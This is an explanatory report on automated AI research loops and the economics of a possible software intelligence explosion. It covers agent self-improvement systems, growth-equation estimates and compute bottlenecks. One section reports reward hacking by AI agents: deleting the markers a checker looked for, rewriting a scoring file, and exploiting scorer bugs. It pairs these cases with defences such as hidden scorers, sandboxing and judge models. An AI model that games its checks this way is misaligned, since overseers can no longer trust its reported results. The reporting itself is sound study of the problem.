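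After a run that produced 80 variants, took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, the best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 percent. A leading open-source agent designed by people solved 51 percent of the same tasks. The improvements were practical, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, retrying after an empty answer, and making several attempts and picking the best. Part of the gain comes from changes that use more inference per task.

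Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to measure what each contributed:

| Version | SWE-bench tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% |
| Always chooses the best variant as parent | 39.7% |
| The first agent writes all the changes | 39.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working variant | 23.0% |

The full method scored 11 points higher than the version in which the first agent writes all the changes. This is the best evidence that better agents were also better at improving agents, although the full run cost about twice as much.

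The evidence is mixed on whether the gains carried over to other models and tests. The design that evolved on SWE-bench also worked with other models, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19 to 59.5 percent and OpenAI's o3-mini from 23 to 33 percent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it raised the score from 14.2 to 28.9 percent, although it had not evolved on that test. A second design, which evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini, solved 38 percent of the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7 percent of the full test. It added only about one point with Claude models, perhaps because it mainly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini.

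### Automated research loops in 2026

In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, which applies the loop to the code that trains a small language model. As Karpathy (2026) describes it, an agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the score improves. The score is the model's loss on text kept out of training, and the agent may not edit the file that computes it.

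VentureBeat reported that one overnight run of 126 experiments reduced the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. A two-day run made about 700 changes and kept about 20. Together, those 20 shortened the time to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. That is an 11 percent reduction, or about 0.6 percent per successful change. The gains therefore carried over to a larger model, though still a small one by commercial standards.

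Other users connected 35 such agents over a peer-to-peer network, and the agents ran 333 experiments in one night. When one agent found a better way to set the initial weights, 23 others adopted it within hours. According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), Karpathy expects all leading AI companies to work this way, with swarms of agents tuning small models and people or agents applying the best ideas to larger ones.

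Critics told Karpathy that companies had automated such searches for years. He replied that older methods were far weaker because they couldn't write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments in the same way. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Karpathy's own task. Each method had three runs and 24 hours of training time on one chip, enough for about 300 experiments or more.

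| Method | Average best loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.991 |
| Random settings | 0.9873 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code | 0.9770 |
| Best classical method | 0.9768 |
| Classical method with suggestions from Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

The agent and the best classical method effectively tied, since the difference between them was far smaller than the variation between runs. The classical method didn't need a language model, and the comparison leaves out the cost of running one. But the classical method could only adjust 14 settings within ranges that people had chosen, while an agent can add something new to the program. Combining the two worked best. Newer models may do better alone, as Claude Fable 5 did on the speedrun's optimizer.

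### Which systems closed the loop

A search can produce a much better program without making the next search any better, which recursive self-improvement requires.

| System | What it copies | Does the result improve the next search? |
|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | Weights and hyperparameters | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Code | Slightly, through faster training of Gemini |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent design | Yes, but the model stays the same |
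| Autoresearch | Training code | No, the code trains a different and much weaker model |

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to a complete loop, because the program modifies itself. But Claude's weights and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model limits what the agent can do. They suggest that later versions could rewrite their own training code, which would take far more compute to test.

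Later systems have changed more parts of the search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates a parent by all its descendants instead of its own score. Another successor, Hyperagents, lets agents edit the procedure that modifies them, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that it brought gains in several fields. Both systems still improve the program around a model rather than the model itself.

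AlphaEvolve helped improve Gemini models, including the ones it runs on, by speeding up their training. But people chose the problem and put the result into use, and the gain was small. If each improvement shortened training by 1 percent, it would take 69 of them to halve the time.

### Selection also multiplies cheating

Scores don't distinguish better programs from programs that exploit a mistake in the scoring. If a program that exploits such a mistake gets the highest score, the loop copies it and builds the next generation on it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless.

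Larger searches are more likely to include a variant that cheats. Suppose each variant independently had a 0.8 percent chance of cheating. The chance that at least one cheated would be 8 percent among 10 variants, 55 percent among 100 and nearly 100 percent among 1,000. Going from 10 variants to 1,000 would improve the best honest variant only from 1.5 to 3.2 standard deviations above the average.

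Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they had never run. The software added special markers whenever an agent used a tool, so if the scorer found those markers in the agent's own text, the agent had made up the result. After two changes, one variant got a perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers that the scorer checked for. The best honest solution scored 1.67, so a search that ranked solutions by score alone would have placed it below that variant.

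A cheat can also be an ordinary bug that happens to score well. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) searched for programs that shrink a model's KV cache by discarding the least useful tokens. In two of four early runs, the winning program scored 95.6, the same as a model with its full cache, because it left out the step that discards tokens and the scorer didn't check how many remained. In a later run, the final program exploited the scoring again, and the researchers reported an earlier one instead.

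Longer searches tend to widen the gap between the score and real performance. *SpecBench* (2026) compared agents' results on a public scorer, which they could optimize against, with their results on a private one. Cheating was common, and the gap grew with the number of optimization steps. Asking agents to review their own work helped in some cases on one of the two tests but not consistently on the other.

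### Remedies

Hiding the scorer from agents helps keep scores accurate. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that giving agents access to the scorer inflates their scores. A search that can see the scorer's fixed test cases can fit its programs to them, and the score then overstates how well the programs do on new cases. When the scorer was kept private, scores remained a good guide to performance on new cases. Hiding the scorer doesn't always prevent cheating, however, since Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agent that removed the markers. They did find that cheating was more frequent when the code was visible.

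The owner also has to prevent agents from changing the scorer. When *Harmony Harness* (2026) deliberately removed its protections, the agent immediately changed the scoring file, and the run reported 100 percent on every measure. The normal setup runs each test in an isolated environment without network access and restores the scoring files after every change. Even a scorer that nobody can change may reward the wrong thing. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions.

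A second model can look for cheats before they enter the population. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* has a separate agent inspect each variant's code and bars suspected cheats from becoming parents. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) used a similar check while training a model for machine-learning work, after small models had learned to shuffle the sample answers and submit them. A judge model looks for such tricks before the code runs, and the model being trained loses half a point for each one found. Reviewers still miss some cheats, so the UK's AI Security Institute says it treats its own counts of cheating as lower bounds.

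Changing the tasks during the search makes it harder for a program to succeed by exploiting one task. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) applied this to agents that design training rewards for a simulated four-legged robot. The search scored the agents on walking, and the final test was jumping. All five searches with changing tasks produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five with fixed tasks. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

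The most general remedy is a held-out test that plays no part in selection. In an image-generation experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues selected models with one quality score and reported another, because they expected direct selection to overfit the measure they cared about. The reported score still rose, from 6.45 to 6.89. But a held-out test loses its value if the owner keeps using it to choose between variants, because it then becomes part of the scorer. One user asked Karpathy whether hundreds of experiments would "spoil" the validation data in this way. The 11 percent speedup on a larger model is therefore better evidence for autoresearch than the lower loss on the text the agent had used to select its changes.

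## When copies that do AI research would speed up AI progress

Suppose AI systems take over all the research that improves AI software, and the company that owns them buys no more chips. Each improvement lets the same chips run more or better copies, which then look for the next improvement, usually a harder one to find. Progress accelerates if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of its work.

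Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's paper on the software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone keeps accelerating AI progress. A company has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes 50 percent longer than the last, even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

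Now suppose that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The second takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. The third takes four and a half, which four researchers write in a little over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so all the doublings, however many there are, fit into eight months. No company can run infinitely many researchers, so this pattern has to stop eventually, but many doublings could happen first.

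Progress speeds up if each doubling takes fewer than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it takes more. At exactly twice as many, the workforce grows just fast enough for every doubling to take two months.

### The growth equation

Economists describe the same race with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain economic growth. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. In the form that Chan and colleagues use, it is

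dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, E is the amount of research labor, and dA/dt is the speed at which quality rises. If A goes from 1 to 2, the same chips can do twice as much AI work.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much researchers duplicate each other's work. Doubling the labor makes progress 2^λ times as fast. That is twice as fast if λ is 1, but only about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5, because many of the new researchers find things that others would have found anyway.

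The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If no research is duplicated, each doubling of software quality takes 2^β times as much research as the one before. In Eth and Davidson's example, if the number of papers needed for each doubling triples, β is about 1.58, and if it rises by half, β is about 0.58.

Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

(dA/dt) / A = E^λ / A^β

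With a fixed human staff, E^λ stays the same while A^β grows, so progress slows. Companies have avoided this by hiring. To keep the growth rate steady, E^λ must grow as fast as A^β.

AI researchers change the top of the fraction. If software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, E is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes

(dA/dt) / A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. The growth rate now rises with A whenever λ is larger than β. Researchers usually state this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Above 1, each doubling of quality comes sooner than the last. At exactly 1, the doublings are evenly spaced, and below 1 they get further and further apart.

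The assumption that E is proportional to A is safest when better software only makes a model cheaper to run. It is less certain when the software makes the model smarter, because nobody knows whether doubling training efficiency doubles research labor. If research labor grows only as A^s, the condition becomes s × r > 1. If s is 0.5, r must exceed 2.

### Two worked cases

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI. That makes r about 1.39, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last (2^(−0.39) ≈ 0.76). They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software currently takes to double training efficiency. The table compares this with a case in which λ is 0.81 and β is the same, so each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last.

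| Doubling of software quality | Time if λ = 1.40 (r = 1.39) | Time if λ = 0.81 (r = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2nd | 3.4 months | 5.2 months |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 5.9 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 7.8 months |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 13.6 months |
| All nine together | 17 months | 75 months |

In the accelerating case, progress is more than ten times as fast after 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. The same formula implies that software quality would become infinite two months later. Chan and colleagues note that r must fall below 1 before then, because there is a physical limit to what a given set of chips can do.

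The value of 1.40 for λ is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress, while most models assume that λ can't exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), who give the estimates in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, also call such a value unrealistic. They explain that the available data can't determine λ and β separately, and hope the ratio between them is more reliable.

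Even if the ratio r is right, the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r at 1.39 reduces β to 0.72, and each doubling then takes 82 percent as long as the last. Progress still accelerates, but it takes about 23 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast, and the software has to improve about 4,000-fold in that time instead of 500-fold.

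A loop that slows down can still be fast at first. In another of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and AI software takes a month to become twice as good. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times as good in about ten months.

Neither column of the table includes the jump in speed that could come when millions of copies take over from thousands of people. Forethought guesses that this jump would shorten the doubling time from about six months to one or two months. The jump would happen only once and doesn't require r to exceed 1. Taken literally, the equation gives a far bigger jump, because with λ at 0.81, a thousand times as much labor makes progress about 270 times as fast. Trammell's limit on how many researchers can work in parallel is one reason to distrust that figure.

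### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work of research, because the same equation describes human research. When software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research labor. Forethought cites a survey of many kinds of algorithms in which the typical algorithm became 28 percent more efficient per year on large problems. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year over a similar period, which would make r roughly 4. Forethought warns that this estimate is especially uncertain.

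Estimates for fields closer to AI are lower:

| Field | How researchers measured progress | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Ratings of chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) |
| Computer vision | Compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) |
| Language models | Compute needed to train a model to a fixed performance | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) |

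Researchers at Epoch AI made the chess estimate, and Ho and Whitfill made the other two. For reinforcement learning, Ho and Whitfill's range is even wider, from 0.38 to 2.71. Epoch AI's estimates for two older kinds of problem-solving software were 1.1 and 3.5.

Language models are the most relevant field, and their whole range lies above 1. The central estimate for chess is below 1, and it is based on the best data, because chess programs have ratings for each point in time. For the other fields, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement over the whole period. However, chess programs may be a poor guide to how language models improve.

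Forethought thinks such figures leave out a lot of progress. They measure how efficiently developers train a model, but developers also improve models after training and give them better tools. New abilities can also be worth more than lower costs. Forethought allows up to a factor of two for each of these omissions, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 because all the historical data come from a time when computing power was growing quickly.

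### Why growing compute distorts the estimates

Between 2012 and 2023, AI researchers had more chips every year, so they could run more and larger experiments and find methods that work well only in large training runs. If the extra chips caused part of the software progress, dividing that progress by the growth in labor alone overestimates r. A software intelligence explosion would have to continue without new chips.

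Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter, using figures for OpenAI since the release of ChatGPT. Each year, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency across the field tripled. As continuous rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1 per year, respectively. Compute accounted for roughly two-thirds of research spending, so they gave compute growth two-thirds of the weight and staff growth one-third. Research inputs therefore grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 per year. Dividing efficiency growth by input growth gives an r of 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96.

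That figure applies when labor and compute grow together. If compute stays fixed while labor grows, two-thirds of the input stops growing, and the effective r falls to a third of its value. The same correction lowers the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1.

The more easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, the smaller the correction should be. If they can't make up for it at all, progress depends on chips alone and no value of r leads to an explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily researchers can make up for missing chips using data from four leading AI companies, but their two ways of analyzing the data gave opposite answers.

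The other weaknesses of the estimates don't all point in the same direction:

- The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs models, but the published estimates for AI measure how efficiently it trains them.
- Ho and Whitfill used the number of research papers in a field to measure labor, which misses ideas from elsewhere. For example, language models use a technique called residual connections that owes much to computer vision. If the neglected research grew more slowly than the research they counted, the true r is higher.
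- They had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped it up.
- Some software progress comes from better training data, which more researchers may or may not be able to supply.

Jones's equation also has a good record only in tests on economies where the number of researchers grew by a few percent a year, whereas an AI workforce might grow a thousandfold within a few years.

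The estimates are therefore good evidence that r isn't far from 1, at least while compute is growing. They can't show whether r would be above or below 1 if compute were held fixed. Ho and Whitfill conclude that more analysis of old data won't help much, and recommend experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing what they discover.

### Many weak researchers and one strong one

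The equation treats research labor as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI objects to this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible. The equation also implies that enough copies of a weak model would equal a strong one.

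Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary, and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all, and people have to do the rest. Efficiency is how much work AI does on its share with a given amount of compute.

If AI can't do enough of the research tasks, the tasks left to humans limit research output. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how well progress on one task can substitute for progress on another, AI that can do half of the tasks raises output to at most about six times what the human staff could produce alone, even with unlimited compute. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

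Without enough efficiency, AI can do almost every task, but there are too few copies to do them all because each newly automated task has to share the same chips with the others. Efficiency gains let more copies run on those chips, which acts like population growth among AI researchers. Tadepalli shows that acceleration can't last without these gains.

Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency improves at a continuous rate of 0.92 per year and research labor grows at 0.86. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 1.07 for efficiency. This means that doubling the total research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of two that acceleration requires.

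Capability is harder to measure, because there is no public list of all AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half of the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and an earlier study attributes 46 percent of the growth to better software. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. These figures give a capability return of 3.45, well above 1.

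All these numbers are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the ranges in the literature:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the input ranges used in the simulations, and the data are too poor and too old to support a precise probability. The more robust result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations.

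The rate of efficiency progress also accounts for most of the disagreement. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Three of Tadepalli's four sources put the rate at 0.92 to 1.17 per year, but the fourth puts it at 0.09. That study counts only improvements that work equally well in training runs of any size. Over 11 years, these made training about 2.6 times as efficient, while methods that depend on scale made it 2,700 times as efficient. If only the improvements that don't depend on scale continued once compute stopped growing, the efficiency return would be about 0.1 instead of 1.07. The disagreement is therefore about how much of past progress depended on more chips.

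In Tadepalli's model, AI progress can accelerate without AI taking over every task, as long as the share of tasks left to humans shrinks fast enough. But the model leaves out the compute that experiments need. It also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, which may underestimate what such an AI could contribute.

### How much research a better model adds

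Companies already use AI in research, so one can also ask whether each new model speeds up research enough to keep the loop going. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in human labor or compute. They measure AI by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and multiply three numbers:

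(return to research) × (extra research per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency)

Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three numbers exceeds 1. The first, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which makes the return 1. They find that scores rise by about 6.5 points when training compute increases by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that the same increase in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, so the last number is about 6.5. The middle number then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

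Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, and those points have to roughly double the amount of research done.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume AI gave engineers no clear benefit when the earlier model was released. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which is well below 15 percent.

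Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, or only about 2 to 4 percent per point by the same arithmetic. Research also involves more than the tasks that engineers do faster with AI, so research output should rise by less than their productivity.

But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe it is rising. They point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests its researchers find the newer models much more useful.

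The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when all kinds of software progress are counted. If only that figure changed, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would be about 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent they observe. If research effort is instead growing fourfold a year because companies now run so many agents, the threshold rises to about 19 percent. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying which numbers AI companies would have to publish than for showing that acceleration is still far off.

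### Why an explosion doesn't follow automatically

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to come sooner than the last, and AI that designs better AI may not meet that condition. In the case with r at 0.80, AI does all the research, every system designs a better successor, and the improvements never stop, but the ninth doubling takes three times as long as the first. This case is a counterexample to Good's 1965 claim that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

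Progress can also accelerate for a while and then stall. By Amdahl's law, if AI speeds up only one of two parts of training that use equal resources, training as a whole can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI improves some algorithms much more easily than others and some are already close to their limits. For example, code that uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

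The acceleration may also be limited to some abilities. AI might improve rapidly at algorithms, software and mathematics, where it can check its results quickly, and much more slowly at work that has no clear test. Self-improvement requires only the abilities that help AI research, so it could keep accelerating while most of the economy changed little.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that an intelligence explosion would require growth to accelerate for a long time, and that supporters have not provided enough evidence for such an extraordinary claim. Several of his reasons are general facts about technological progress: good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, and physical limits eventually stop any kind of growth. He adds that computing power has had to grow exponentially to bring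 linear gains in tasks such as playing chess.

The growth equation already includes the first of these reasons. As ideas get harder to find, β gets larger, but this stops the acceleration only if β exceeds λ. In computer chips, for example, each improvement takes more and more research effort. Even so, Forethought cites an estimate that the price of computing power has halved about seven times for each doubling of total research spending, though it warns that this may be somewhat too high. If the estimate is even roughly right, r can be far above 1 even in an industry where ideas have become much harder to find.

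Physical limits would eventually end an explosion, but it could still be very large. Forethought sees no good reason to think that these limits are only just above the capabilities of the first AI systems able to replace human researchers. Developers will probably train those systems with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, so there should be considerable room to make learning more efficient.

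Linear gains from exponential inputs are harder to interpret, because they depend on the measurement scale. A chess rating or a test score may rise by the same number of points with each doubling of inputs while the value of each point grows. The loop depends on how much research the extra points add, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 9 percent. If that figure stayed so low, Thorstad's objection would probably be correct for AI research.

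The objection about bottlenecks has no general answer. Tadepalli's human-only tasks and the compute for experiments could both be bottlenecks, and only data from inside AI companies can show how much they matter. Thorstad is also right that the acceleration would have to last. In Chan and colleagues' example, r has to stay above 1 through at least eight doublings for progress to become ten times as fast, and nobody has seen that happen with a fixed number of chips.

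### What AI researchers think

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

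Many of the others still doubted that growth would be explosive. Researchers gave technical reasons for skepticism in 16 interviews. They cited compute as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas but would have trouble telling the good ones from the bad.

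Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a whole field, partly because nobody can recognize such ideas in advance.

Each group had an explanation for the other's views. People with company experience said they had watched earlier objections to AI progress prove false. Academics said that decades of broken promises had made their field cautious, and one said that people who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Skeptics added that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. The companies also attract people who already believe in rapid progress, so working there may not be what convinced them.

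The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view, because the 182 people Field and colleagues invited were not a random sample. The study's definition of an intelligence explosion also combined exponential growth with rounds of improvement that each go faster than the last. If r equals 1, growth is exponential but each doubling takes as long as the last, so the interviewees may not all have had the same outcome in mind.

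Forecasts have a similar problem because forecasters answer different questions. In August 2025, METR asked experts how likely it was that effective compute, which combines chips with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median was 20 percent, while a group of forecasters with strong track records said 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast could come true even if r is below 1 and each successor takes longer to build than the last.

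## How computing power limits the loop and how fast it can expand

An AI company can use its chips to run copies of its model as researchers, run the experiments those copies design, train the next model, or serve the customers whose payments fund the rest. As long as the number of chips is fixed, running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for the other uses.

### How a company divides its chips

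Roughly half of OpenAI's computing power goes to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of that research compute went into final training runs in 2024. The other 90 percent went into experiments, meaning any training that didn't directly produce the weights of a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI models as researchers.

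A simple formula shows why a company shouldn't use all its research chips to run copies. Suppose research output is proportional to (researchers)^(1/3) × (experiments)^(2/3). These weights follow *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill put compute at about two-thirds of research spending.

| Share of research chips that run AI researchers | Research output compared with the best split |
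|---|---|
| 1% | 40% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 33% | 100% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 39% |

A company that uses 90 percent of its research chips to run AI researchers does about as badly as one that uses 1 percent, because only 10 percent of the chips are left for testing ideas. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers but no more experiments, output rises by only 26 percent.

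The formula assumes a particular answer to the main question, which is how well extra researchers can make up for missing experiments.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to wages, companies use about 20 percent more compute per employee when σ is 2, but only about 5 percent more when it is 0.5. When σ is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes and enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but when it is below 1, they are complements and the supply of compute limits research output no matter how many researchers there are.

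Whitfill and Wu show what this means for a software intelligence explosion. In the terms of the growth equation, where λ measures duplicated work and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, the condition is:

- λ > β if σ is above 1, which is the familiar r > 1.
- λ × (labor's share of research) > β if σ is exactly 1. With a labor share of one-third, this is the correction that put all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below the threshold.
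- β < 0 if σ is below 1. Ideas would have to get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible, because a fixed human staff could then cause an explosion without AI.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data from 2014 to 2024 on wages, staff numbers, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

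The first analysis counts compute in arithmetic operations and gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that researchers could easily make up for a shortage of chips. The second counts how many experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. Its σ of −0.10 is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, additional researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments grows with them.

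The analyses disagree because operations were getting cheaper while large experiments were getting more expensive. Suppose that every year the price of an operation halves and the largest training run grows fourfold. The cost of an experiment that uses 1 percent as much compute as the largest run then doubles each year. The four companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If they were buying operations, which had become cheaper, this suggests that compute was replacing labor. But it suggests that they couldn't do without large experiments if that was what they were buying, since those had become more expensive.

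Much therefore depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models. If they must, better algorithms don't relieve the shortage of computing power, because they make the experiments and the largest training run more effective by the same factor. If researchers can learn enough from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many on the same hardware.

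The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs, though the two sources may define research differently. The one-third assumption also keeps the number of large experiments constant, which Whitfill and Wu warn could make their second estimate badly wrong.

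If the first estimate were right, taking the size of training runs into account shouldn't change the result, but it does. The estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. Both analyses treat all researchers as equally good, so neither measures what smarter or faster researchers could do with the same chips.

### How low the ceiling could be

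If σ is below 1, the ceiling on research speed falls as σ falls. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this ceiling with a standard economic formula that gives compute and labor equal weight. With fixed compute and unlimited labor, research can become at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times as fast as it is today. The table shows this ceiling and the speedups from smaller increases in labor under the same formula.

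| σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labor | Speed with 1,000,000 times the labor | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

The first row is close to an estimate for American manufacturing, which researchers at Epoch AI have used to argue that a software explosion would not last long. Estimates of σ for the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would make progress at most about 2 to 100 times as fast. Forethought thinks AI research is more flexible, with σ most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a thousandfold increase in labor still makes progress 10 to 32 times as fast.

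Forethought doubts the low economic estimates partly because they often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI could raise it many thousandfold. Nobody has tested the formula that far, which is as good a reason to distrust Forethought's higher estimates as the low ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies eventually reorganize to use whatever is abundant. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganize AI research in days or weeks, though they might need experiments to find out which new way of working is better.

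AI systems that do research could also become smarter, and so get more out of each experiment. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in the field were as good as the best employee instead of the typical one. Their median answer was six times. This is only a guess by eight people, but the economic estimates leave out the effect of smarter researchers entirely.

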